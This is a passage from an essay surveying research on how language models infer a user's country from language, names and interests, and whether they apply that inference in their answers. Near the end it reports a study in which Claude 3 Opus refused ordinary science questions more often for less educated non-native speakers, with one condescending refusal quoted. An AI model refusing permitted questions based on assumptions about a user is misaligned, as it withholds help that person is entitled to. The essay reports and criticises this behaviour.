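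In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) suggest that poor language support pushes people towards English. They examined how some 55,000 regular users in 227 countries and territories wrote to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower.

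Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with the chatbot to how well models did in that language on a test of academic knowledge. People rarely used languages with an average score below about 65 out of 100, and above that level, use tended to rise with the score. The African languages in the comparison averaged 41, and people hardly used them.

This gives the argument for coverage some indirect support. If a model becomes good at Yoruba, more Nigerians may write to it in Yoruba, and their messages will reveal much more about them. But the study is descriptive, and early users in poorer countries may simply be more educated than their neighbours and more used to working in English. Models have improved since 2024, yet the donated histories from India and Nigeria, which run into the winter of 2025–26, are still mostly in English. English is an official language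 in both countries, and many people there learned to write about work and school in it, so they may keep using it with chatbots whatever other languages the models can read.

### Four users whose language misleads

The user in Lagos who asked about percentiles wrote in English, as Nigerians usually do when asking for help. If the model treats English as a sign that she is American, it will explain jollof rice to her but not the SAT. Teaching the model more Igbo or Hausa doesn't help, because she didn't use either language.

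A student who grew up in Houston speaking Spanish at home might ask in Spanish how to apply to university. A model that assumes she is in Mexico might explain the SAT, which she has already taken, and mention the EXANI-II, an entrance exam that many Mexican universities use, without saying what it is. Because she counts as a US user, these errors raise the US error rate and narrow the familiarity gap without improving answers for anyone outside the US.

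An Indian engineer in Berlin asks a model in English about her first German tax return. German rules apply, and she needs an explanation of *Steuerklasse*, the German system of tax classes, but not of *lakh*, the South Asian word for 100,000. Her use of English doesn't identify either country. Adding her location to the prompt would lead the model to apply the right rules, but it could make the explanations worse, because the model might then respond as if she had grown up with German tax terms.

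A Portuguese speaker's country is easier to guess, since Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal. A model that always assumes Brazil will be right about 95 percent of the people in the two countries and wrong about everyone in Portugal. This is how models come to neglect the smaller countries that share a language, as the LocQA test found. Better coverage helps because a model that knows both varieties well can often tell them apart by vocabulary. A bus, for example, is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal. However, many short questions contain no such word.

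### When Chinese replaces English as the clue

Wang and Suresh audited seven models and found that they often treated the language of a prompt as a sign of the user's country. The prompts asked about laws and public services without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. The table breaks down these answers by the developer's country.

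| Developer's country and prompt language | Mainly US | Mainly China | Another single country | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models, English | 70% | 1% | 21% | 8% |
| US models, Chinese | 0% | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Chinese models, English | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 6% | 46% | 1% | 47% |

All seven models used China's rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English, whatever the instructions. A milder instruction to be helpful, direct and concise did not remove the pattern. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first annotator on 83 percent of them.

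The language of a message affects which country a model assumes. This gives the third premise some support, since a person in Shanghai who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance will usually want China's rules. But the models have only replaced one default with another. Someone in Chicago who reads Chinese more easily than English needs American rules in either language. She gets them by default if she asks in English, but she may get China's rules if she asks in Chinese. A Nigerian or an Indian who writes in English still gets the American default.

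The audit probably makes Chinese look like a stronger clue than it is. The prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. At least one used the mainland's legal term for its procedure for reviewing administrative decisions. A model could reasonably take such details as signs of mainland China. Wang and Suresh warn that the wording differs between the two languages and that companies may add hidden instructions for particular regions. They recommend treating language as only a weak sign of which country's rules apply.

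Language may be better evidence of what someone knows than of which rules apply to her. If the woman in Chicago moved there from Chengdu last year, an answer about Chinese unemployment insurance would still be useless to her. But the inference behind it would be partly right, because she would probably need an explanation of a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. Her niece, who grew up in Chicago and writes to the same chatbot in Chinese, wouldn't need that explanation. The audit would score the answers to both women identically, so as a proxy for assumed familiarity, its penalty for inferring from language would be too harsh for the aunt and about right for the niece.

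Canada shares a language with its neighbour, the United States. In one experiment, the free version of ChatGPT answered 72 questions five times each, and none of the questions named a country. Most of the topics concerned institutions, and answers on these frequently relied on American laws, agencies and procedures without saying so. But the answers about values consistently stressed community and public provision, which Canadians would find familiar. In *The world’s leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, McIntyre reports a separate study in which leading models' views often matched those of Canadians.

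This combination could make the American default harder to notice, because readers have less reason to check which country's rules an answer describes if its values sound Canadian. This is a guess, since the experiment analysed only ChatGPT's answers and not how readers responded to them. The experiment does show that a model's answers can reflect a country's values while assuming the wrong institutions, so testing for values is a poor way to find out which country the answers assume the user lives in.

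### The same advice in six languages

The effect of language goes beyond laws. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, all without cultural details. They put each request to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers per language from each model.

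The researchers then translated all the answers into English and asked another model to assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language. A request in Hindi therefore tended to produce advice set in India, even though the user had asked only for general advice.

The test probably overstates the effect. The list of labels has no option for an answer that belongs to no particular culture, so the judge had to assign even neutral advice to a culture. The judge also saw each question beside its answer, and since the paper describes translating only the answers, the language of the question may have revealed the culture. The labels are also broad. "African" covers more than fifty countries, and advice can be recognisably African and still mention things that a reader in Mombasa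 has never heard of.

Even so, the result suggests that models already do part of what the third premise requires. They infer the setting from the language, which for most people who write in Hindi will be better than assuming an American setting. The inference will be wrong for some, such as a user raised in London who writes in Hindi for practice.

Jain and Chopra also found that the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. They checked whether their judge was just biased against Hindi by having it score English answers translated into Hindi and Hindi answers translated into English. The answers originally written in English scored higher, so the answers did seem to differ in quality.

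A Hindi speaker may therefore have to choose between a better answer in English and an answer in Hindi that fits her background. If she writes in English, she removes the clue that she is Indian. Improving a model's Hindi would reduce the answer quality she gives up by writing in Hindi. Better coverage could help in this way too, but it would reveal nothing more about people who keep writing in English.

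### How much a model could gain from language

Language is still evidence about the writer, and a model should use it. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical tasks set in particular cultures, compared questions in their original languages with English translations. One setup answered 44.5 percent of the originals correctly and 36.4 percent of the translations. Translation may have lost some detail, so the clue given by the language may not explain the whole difference. But models usually do better in English, and here the benefit of the original language outweighed that advantage.

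How much the clue is worth depends on the language. Suppose a model has to decide whether to explain a *hanko*, the personal seal that people in Japan use to sign documents. The numbers are again invented, and the threshold for leaving a term unexplained is 0.6, as before. Suppose 97 percent of people who write in Japanese live in Japan, where 98 percent know the word, and 70 percent of the others know it too. The chance that a writer of Japanese knows it is

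0.98 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.97

so the model should leave it unexplained. If it ignored the language and treated the writer as a random user, with a 2 percent chance of living in Japan and a 10 percent chance of knowing the word otherwise, its estimate would be only 0.12, and it would explain the seal to almost everyone who already had one.

For English, take the SAT, which 95 percent of Americans and 20 percent of other people know in the earlier example. Suppose 30 percent of English writers are American, in line with the rough estimate from ChatGPT's figures, but the model assumes 70 percent. Its estimate is then 0.725, so it leaves the SAT unexplained. With the true share, the estimate is

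0.95 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.425

and the model explains it. The table shows how many writers each choice misjudges.

| Language and term | What the model does with the language | Result | Writers misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, *hanko* | Ignores it | explained | 97% |
| Japanese, *hanko* | Weighs it correctly | left unexplained | 3% |
| English, SAT | Treats it as too American | left unexplained | 57.5% |
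| English, SAT | Weighs it correctly | explained | 42.5% |

Weighing the language correctly removes nearly all the errors in Japanese but only about a quarter in English. Even so, the total harm in English falls by about half if leaving a term unexplained is 1.5 times as bad as explaining it needlessly. But the model still gives everyone the same answer, so the familiarity gap only changes direction, as in the earlier example, and a better estimate of who writes in English can't close it.

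To do better, the model needs clues that differ between people who write in the same language, such as spelling, place names and local words. Some of these are very strong. Suppose a quarter of all English messages come from South Asia, and the word *lakh* appears in one in 200 of those but only one in 100,000 from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, a message containing *lakh* has a 99.4 percent chance of coming from South Asia.

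A model can only draw this conclusion if it has learned who uses the word, which it could do from Indian newspapers written in English. Developers who count languages can easily overlook this kind of coverage, because it adds none to the total. But 199 of 200 South Asian messages in the example do not contain the word, and for those the estimate stays at almost exactly 25 percent.

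## Whether models apply what they know and infer about a user

The fourth premise of the argument for coverage is that a model applies what it knows and infers about its user when it writes. A bad answer alone can't test this premise, because the model may have lacked the knowledge, inferred the wrong thing, or failed to apply what it had. Researchers have to check knowledge, inference and application separately, or change one while holding the others fixed.

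### The colour of a pumpkin

When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". When the question specifies pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the explicit–implicit localization gap, the difference in how often a model gives the local answer when the user states a country and when only the language hints at one.

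They measured the gap with nearly 12,000 questions about the US, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. Each question had two possible answers, usually an American one and a local one. Some asked about the user, such as "In which city do I most likely live?", with Chicago and Istanbul as the options. Others asked about customs, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The researchers prepared each question in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They then calculated

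gap = P(local answer | question in English, country stated) − P(local answer | question in the local language, country not stated)

If a model chose the Turkish answer 90 percent of the time when an English question stated the country, and 60 percent of the time when the question was in Turkish but didn't state the country, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

For most of the seven models, the gap was usually above 10 points. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. The largest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali for Aya 8B, which its developers built to be multilingual.

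The Aya figure suggests that a multilingual model does not necessarily adapt to its users, but it probably overstates the failure to adapt. The formula compares an English question with a Bengali one, so a model that reads Bengali badly will have a large gap regardless of how it uses the user's country. In other cases, weak language skills are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Gemma 2 9B, the model the researchers examined most closely, adding the country to questions in the local language produced the most consistent local answers.

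The size of the effect also depended on the kind of question. For Gemma 2 9B, stating the country raised the share of local answers from 43 to 100 percent on questions about cities and from 61 to 91 percent on questions about names, but only from 75 to 86 percent on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. The city and name questions mostly require the model to guess who the user is, and a model may have good reason not to guess. Without a stated country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions.

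When the model answered wrongly in this experiment, it may not have treated Turkish as a sign that the user was in Turkey (a failure of the third premise), or it may have made that inference and not used it (a failure of the fourth). Missing knowledge can't explain most of the errors, because the same model usually gave the local answer once it was told the country.

### One local word

Adding a single word from the relevant culture to the start of each question greatly reduced the gap in every model and language. For Turkey, the word was "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" or "nazar" (a charm against the evil eye). Mentioning a local food or currency therefore seems to help users even when they never say where they live.

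Part of the drop may occur simply because a prompt that begins with "Istanbul" makes "Istanbul" a more likely answer to a question about cities, even if the model infers nothing about the user. That association would not help a model decide whether to explain the SAT. The model would have to infer from "Istanbul" that the user is Turkish, and then infer what Turkish people know about American exams.

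### Finding the local setting inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for the point inside Gemma 2 9B where a local setting affects the answer. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces an internal state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. In activation patching, researchers copy the state from one prompt into the same model while it is processing another, and see how the answer changes.

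In one version, the model read an English question about common names with the options "(1) George, (2) Sergey", to which it would answer George. It separately read the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B. The researchers copied the state at the last position of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

- When they copied the state in an early layer, the later layers rebuilt it from the English prompt, and the model still chose George.
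- When they copied it in a late layer, the model answered with a letter, as if it were answering the Russian prompt.
- In between, at about layers 23 to 30, it became more likely to choose Sergey by number. The copied state had carried over the Russian setting without carrying over the finished answer.

The same layers mattered when the copied state came from a prompt that named the country, but the effect was stronger. Language and an explicit mention of the country therefore seem to act in the same layers, with language providing a weaker signal.

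This suggested a way to strengthen the signal. For each country, the researchers took the average internal state on prompts with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average state on the same prompts without it. The difference, called a steering vector, is a list of numbers that roughly represents the effect of stating the country. While the model answered a new prompt, they added the vector to its state at one layer:

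new state = old state + α × steering vector

The number α sets how strongly the vector pushes. The model's weights stayed the same, so it learned nothing new about Turkey.

With two options, a vector could lead the model to the local answer just by pushing it away from the American one. The researchers therefore also tried questions with five options, one for each country, where guessing would give the local answer 20 percent of the time. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer. "Own vector" is the vector for that row's country, and "other countries' vector" is an average that leaves that country out.

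| Country | Language only | Own vector | Other countries' vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 72% | 54% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 31% | 29% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 54% | 57% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 53% | 44% | 84% |
| US | 22% | 60% | 37% | 85% |

When the prompt's language was the only clue to the country, the model was often close to guessing. This was true even in English, where it chose the American answer only 22 percent of the time, so it was not defaulting to the US here. When the prompt named the country, the model gave the local answer at least 84 percent of the time.

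In the column for other countries' vectors, the average used for Turkish contained no contribution from Turkey, so if it pushed towards any particular country, it should have been one of the other four. Yet it raised the share of Turkish answers from 29 to 44 percent. The most natural explanation is that the model already treated Turkish text as coming from a Turkish setting, and the vector made it use that setting when choosing an answer. If so, part of the problem is that the model doesn't apply information it already has.

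The researchers used the layer and strength that worked best for each country, which may make the method look better than it is, and they studied only one fairly small model from 2024. French answers barely changed, and even the best results were well below those from stating the country. Choosing among five answers is also easier than writing a reply. However, a vector built from questions about names also improved answers about cities, and vectors built from English prompts worked on prompts in other languages.

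A related study suggests that language and culture are partly separate inside models. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) looked for individual units active for particular cultures and found they could alter these largely independently of the units tied to languages. This makes it more plausible that a model could get better at writing Turkish without getting better at answering as though the reader were in Turkey.

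### Guessing the country, then answering the question

To find out whether a model makes an inference and then ignores it, researchers have to ask the model for the inference directly. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* does this with CAPRI, a set of short conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture. Each ends with the user asking for a measurement, such as the temperature on a thermometer, the size of a room or the price of a chair. An American user should get the temperature in Fahrenheit, and a French user in Celsius.

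The conversations were in English, so only details such as a name, a phone number or a local newspaper indicated which of ten countries the user came from. In one conversation about a thermometer, the user was James, Zhang Wei or Antoine and gave a phone number in the matching national format. Each conversation had six versions.

| Version | What the model sees before the question |
|---|---|
| Question only | No earlier conversation |
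| Neutral | A conversation without clues to the user's country |
| One clue | The conversation up to the first clue, such as the name Antoine |
| Two clues | The conversation up to the second clue, such as a French phone number |
| Full conversation | Both clues and the rest of the conversation |
| Country stated | The neutral conversation with "I am from France" added |

The model had two separate tasks. In one, it read the conversation and named the user's country. In the other, it looked at the picture and answered the question, and the researchers checked only the unit in its answer. For the second task, they prompted the model to suit its answer to the user's preferences and cultural background but did not tell it to work out what that background was.

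People who had lived in the relevant countries also tried the second task, playing the chatbot. They chose the expected unit 91 percent of the time, so the clues were clear enough for people to use. They chose it 75 percent of the time when the researchers mixed in conversations with American clues.

With no clues, models almost never named the right country. One clue raised their accuracy to about 80 percent, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the correct units 30 to 60 percent of the time without clues, and improved much more slowly as clues were added. This pattern is consistent with a failure of the fourth premise, because a model that identifies a user as French in one task but gives her a price in dollars in the other has not used what it can infer.

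Stating the country narrowed the difference for every model family except Llama, whose 11-billion-parameter model often failed to connect the country with the right unit. Llama's errors may therefore come from missing knowledge or a failure to retrieve it. The other families' improvement shows that they usually had the knowledge.

A model could score well on units without adapting to the user, because most of the ten countries use the metric system. A model that always used metric units for measurements and dollars for prices would be right about 74 percent of the time, weighting each topic by its number of conversations. The models given no clues about the user did worse than that, so they either did not follow this rule consistently or did not always give a usable unit. The best evidence of adaptation would come from Americans, who need Fahrenheit, and from prices, because every country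 in the test has its own currency.

An answer that changes when a clue appears may not have adapted to the user either. In another part of the study, models looked at pictures of clocks and chose words such as "afternoon" and "evening". When one clue pointing to a country was added, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed one answer from "evening" to "night", and it made this same change for nine of the ten countries.

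### Working out the country first

The researchers then let the models reason in writing before answering, which improved their choice of units. Also telling the models to first work out the user's background helped much more. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country.

The comparison is useful because only the instructions change, while the model's stored knowledge, the conversation, the picture and the question stay the same. A model that can work out that Antoine is French, and therefore answer in Celsius, must already know the relevant facts about French names and units. More French text might still make those facts easier to use.

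Larger models benefited more from the instruction. The gap between naming the country and choosing the unit nearly disappeared in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and became small in the largest Qwen and Gemma models, but stayed much wider in their smaller versions. The researchers also searched the written reasoning for cases where the model explicitly used the user's country to choose its answer. When instructed to infer the background first, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did this 71 percent of the time and the 32-billion version 97 percent. For three sizes of Gemma 4, the figures were 3, 37 and 93 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the search relied on words such as "so" and "therefore" and missed some reasoning that made the connection without them.

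An instruction to infer a user's background is also a strong hint that the background matters, and ordinary users don't give one when they ask how warm a room is. Models still improved with reasoning switched on and no such hint, a setup closer to ordinary use, but they less often reasoned all the way from a clue to a country and then to a unit of measurement.

### American users who use metric units

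CAPRI also suggests that models don't always assume a default country. When asked to identify the user's country from a prompt containing only the question, models most often answered that it was unknown. Among the models that named a country, the United States was the most common choice. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named it 94 percent of the time, although the 8-billion version mostly declined to guess.

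When the same models answered questions about measurements, they mostly used metric units, which few Americans would use for room temperature. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave prices in dollars when it had no clues about the user, and other models behaved similarly.

The researchers compared these choices with how often the units appear in a large collection of web text. "USD" appeared about 113 million times, roughly twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined, which could explain why the models chose dollars. But the models preferred metric units for speed, even though about 70 percent of the speed units in the collection were imperial.

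With no clue about who is asking, a model can therefore name the US as the user's country and quote a price in US dollars, yet give a temperature in Celsius. Its defaults may be separate habits rather than assumptions about one imagined reader. If so, measuring its choice of units would reveal little about whether it expects the reader to know the SAT, and correcting one habit might leave the others in place.

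### When the language gives the country away

All of these conversations were in English, but the argument for coverage relies on what other languages reveal about a user. The researchers translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them without having it write out its reasoning. The expected countries were South Korea, France and Brazil.

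The model could easily name the country from the language, even when it saw only the question. This supports the third premise, at least for these three pairs of languages and countries. The gap between naming the country and using its currency was much smaller than in English, but the model still gave 29 percent of prices in dollars when it saw only the translated question, and 5 percent when it saw the full conversation with both clues.

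This small test comes closest to the situation described in the argument for coverage. The model could read the language and identify the country from it, and it must have seen the won, the euro and the real many times in training. It still used the American currency in more than a quarter of its answers to the bare questions. But the test covered one model and one topic, and the drop to 5 percent shows that ordinary details in a conversation can prevent most of these errors. French and Portuguese are also spoken in several countries, so a model that always used the currency of the country it inferred might still have given a user in Montreal or Lisbon the wrong one.

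### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in CAPRI are newer than those Veselovsky and colleagues tested and show the same broad pattern on a different task. A further experiment included Gemma 3, the successor to the Gemma 2 models that Veselovsky and colleagues tested. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where people generally don't open gifts straight away. The models either chose between two possible actions or wrote their own advice, and two other models judged whether that advice fitted the custom.

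| Model | Chose the local custom, no country | Chose it, country stated | Advised it, no country | Advised it, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 75.9% | 87.3% | 51.9% | 74.5% |

As in the Igbo test, the models recognised the right option much more often than they produced a matching answer themselves.

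When the prompt didn't name a country, the advice fitted customs in the US and four other English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country cut this lead to between 7 and 9 points. Most of the disparity came from the missing country, which supports the rival view that models mainly misjudge who is asking. The remaining gap could still reflect the first premise, since a model may know less about customs in other countries. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment did not test whether using the local language would have helped.

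Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal states with and without the country named. In all three models, naming the United States changed the state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. Without a named country, the models were already close to their state for an American setting, which fits the lead of English-speaking countries in the advice.

### Knowing a god but not his name

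However, a model that fails to produce an answer is not always failing to apply what it knows. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) asked 18 open models to name figures from ten mythological traditions. One question asked for the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology, so the models did not have to infer the culture.

The researchers also gave the models sentences that contained the right name and trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from the models' internal states. The classifier was right 79 percent of the time on average. The models chose the right name from ten options 67 percent of the time, but produced it themselves only 26 percent of the time. Larger models within a family usually had a smaller gap between the classifier's accuracy and their own accuracy in producing the name, but the gap remained in every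 family.

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail when turning that information into words. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names was already right 60 percent of the time. Recognising Ukko as Finnish is also easier than recalling his name, for both people and models. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers rarely began with the same word, which looks more like guessing than like suppression of a known name.

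Better language skills do not obviously solve the recall problem either. When the questions were asked in each culture's own language, 17 of the 18 models scored no higher overall than they did in English. But the models tended to miss different names in different languages, so a system that combined answers from both could recover more of them. Multilingual coverage can therefore play a modest role in improving recall.

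### What size and reasoning repair

These experiments give some support to the view that the problem will shrink without special effort. Larger models had smaller gaps in both main studies. Reasoning also helped, and it requires no new data about any country. But larger open models had higher US-bias scores in the LocQA test, although greater accuracy alone can raise that score.

This optimism supports getting models to use what they already know, which is a separate argument from the one for better coverage. The instruction to work out the user's country first did this without teaching models anything new about France or Iran, and the steering vectors also drew on existing knowledge. If the same is true of assumed familiarity, a developer may gain less from adding millions of Bengali web pages than from training the model to consider who is asking.

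The effect of model size is harder to interpret, because larger models usually know more and also reason better. Either difference could explain the smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B. The narrowing in CAPRI is easier to attribute to better use of knowledge, because even the smaller models could usually identify the country, and matching ten countries with their units requires knowing few facts.

Better coverage might also teach a model to apply what it knows about users. A model that has read thousands of conversations between people in Turkey has seen many questions in Turkish with answers that fit Turkey, and it may learn to treat the language as a reason to answer locally. This is plausible, and none of these experiments rules it out, but the effect again depends on the kind of text. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, training on instructions translated from English made Gemma less likely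 to give local answers.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that stating the country in every prompt made stories and other open-ended writing more stereotyped, so this is not a complete remedy either.

### From units to explanations

Units, names and customs are convenient proxies for assumed familiarity because a researcher can look up the right answer. France uses Celsius, for example, but only some people there know what the SAT is.

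Deciding what to explain may also be harder to get right than choosing a unit. A model has to give a temperature in some unit, and the user's country often makes the choice obvious. But it can answer a question about dinner without taking into account whether the user knows what jollof rice is. It can add a short description by default, and the sentence will still read well.

CAPRI's method could test this directly. In separate prompts, researchers could ask a model where a user who mentions Lagos lives, what share of people there know jollof rice, and what she should cook for twenty guests. They could then check whether the last answer still explains the dish.

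A model could explain the dish needlessly without ignoring its inference completely. Suppose that the mention of Lagos lets it infer a 95 percent chance that the user is Nigerian, compared with 10 percent for a message without clues. Let *w* be the weight that it gives to this inference when it writes, with the rest going to its usual guess:

chance used in the answer = *w* × 0.95 + (1 − *w*) × 0.10

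As in the earlier example, 98 percent of Nigerians and 20 percent of other people know jollof rice, and the model explains a term if the user is less than 60 percent likely to know it.

| Weight given to the inference | Chance used that the user is Nigerian | Chance that she knows jollof rice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% | left unexplained |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 61% | left unexplained |
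| 0.4 | 44% | 54% | explained |
| 0 | 10% | 28% | explained |

If asked, a model with a weight of 0.4 would correctly say that the user is probably Nigerian, but it would still explain the dish to her. More knowledge about Nigeria would not change its answer, because even if it learned that every Nigerian knows jollof rice, its estimate of the chance that she knows the dish would rise only to 55 percent.

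## Ways of correcting the assumption and their side effects

The obvious remedy for a wrong guess about a user's country is to tell the model the right one. In the tests of units and customs, stating the country usually produced the local answer. Many chat products already add the user's location to the prompt without showing it to the user, so the model receives the location even when it is irrelevant to the request.

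### Telling the model where the user is

In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) measured the rate of "location leakage", their term for an irrelevant location appearing in an answer. They gave five models 100 requests unconnected with any place, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and repeated each one for users in 193 countries. For a user in Kiribati, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

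Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the country in 0.04 percent of its answers when the prompt contained no location, and in 31.7 percent when the location appeared both in a hidden instruction and in a short profile above the user's message. The table shows the leakage rates for all five models.

| Model | Profile above the message | Hidden instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
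| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

The hidden instruction also told the models to "avoid being generic", which could easily encourage them to add local detail. That can't explain the first column, because the profile contained only the location. Llama's 22.3 percent may come from a smaller sample, since its 1,714 reported leaks would be only 9 percent of 19,300 answers.

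A leak is not always a mistake. When an Australian asks for the plot of an action film, a car chase through Sydney is a reasonable choice, and she will know the city. The measure counts references to places but not explanations, which matter most for assumed familiarity. A model could use location well by no longer explaining jollof rice to Nigerians, and still get a bad score for setting too many stories in Lagos.

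Four of the five models leaked the location more when it was in the profile than when it was in the hidden instruction. Similarly, in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to write while keeping a piece of information secret, and every model leaked more when the secret was in the user's message than when it was in the hidden instruction. In two model families, leakage was low in the smallest models and rose sharply between 8 and 12 billion parameters, so larger models will not necessarily leak less.

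Developers who do not know the location should leave the location field out. When Col and Chan filled it with the word "Unknown", Llama's leakage rate rose from 0.04 percent to between 0.5 and 2.9 percent, and models wrote phrases such as "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals". Training on neutral answers barely changed Llama's leakage and increased Qwen's.

A false location is worse than none. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" through the company's API. The model said it didn't know, but when the developer switched on the web search tool without giving a location, it answered that the user was in the United States. It quoted a line the developer had not written: "The user is in an estimated location of United States." Someone replied that this was expected behaviour and advised developers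 to set the location themselves. The developer also found a setting that removes the line.

The thread is one person's report, but the consequences are easy to work out. In the earlier example of English messages, a model that correctly assumed 30 percent of the writers were American put the chance that the user knew the SAT at 0.425, and explained it. If a hidden line makes the model 95 percent sure that the user is American, the estimate becomes

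0.95 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.91

and a user in Lagos gets no explanation. Anyone who tests a model with web search should check for such a line first, or they may blame the model for an assumption that the software around it supplied.

### Guessing from names and interests

When the user's location is missing, a model can still infer a background from their name or interests. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models made strong assumptions about culture from names alone. A user's name changed the suggestions they received, and when several countries shared a name, models tended to associate it with the dominant country.

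Names are weak evidence of what someone knows, because they are handed down within families, while knowledge of exams, taxes and television depends mostly on where a person has lived. Like the Spanish-speaking student from Houston, a woman called Ngozi may have grown up in Texas and taken the SAT. The CAPRI test rewards models for treating Zhang Wei as a Chinese user, which is fair when a Chinese phone number follows the name. But training a model to do well on such tests might also teach it to assume too much from a name alone.

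Interests can mislead a model in the same way. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as miso soup. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, to see which group the model had placed the user in.

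In Gemma 2 9B, the probe labelled 7.4 percent of users as Asian after neutral conversations and 98.8 percent after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items. But when the user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find out what it assumes about a user.

Stating an identity did not always override the stereotype. Llama's internal state pointed to the wrong gender for up to 38.6 percent of users who had stated theirs. Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by pushing the internal state towards the stated group. When users had stated nothing, pushing it towards "no information" made the answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. As with the "Unknown" placeholder, replacing one assumption with another was easier than making the model assume nothing.

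The study covered age, gender, race and social class but not nationality, and its probes may not work on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on messages that stated the user's traits. These probes scored at least 0.98 on other messages of that kind, where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations, where the task was to recover the model's own guesses about the user, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Models evidently represent traits they have inferred differently from traits the user has stated.

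### Worse answers for people who describe themselves

A user who says where she comes from may get a worse answer as a result. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin, none of which changed the correct answers.

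All three models in the study answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent without a user biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The model gave the answer to other users but withheld it from this one because of what it assumed this person could know.

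Country mattered less than education. Among highly educated users from the US, China and Iran, only Claude's accuracy depended significantly on country. It did worse for Iranians, but better for both Chinese users than with no biography. Among less educated users, accuracy fell for all three countries in most of the tests, and country had a stronger effect.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and are no longer current. Many of the biographies were also caricatures written by a language model, and few people describe their background before asking a science question. The results are best read as evidence about past models, and as a reason for developers to check that adding a user's background changes only the parts of an answer that should depend on it.

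### Looking up local information

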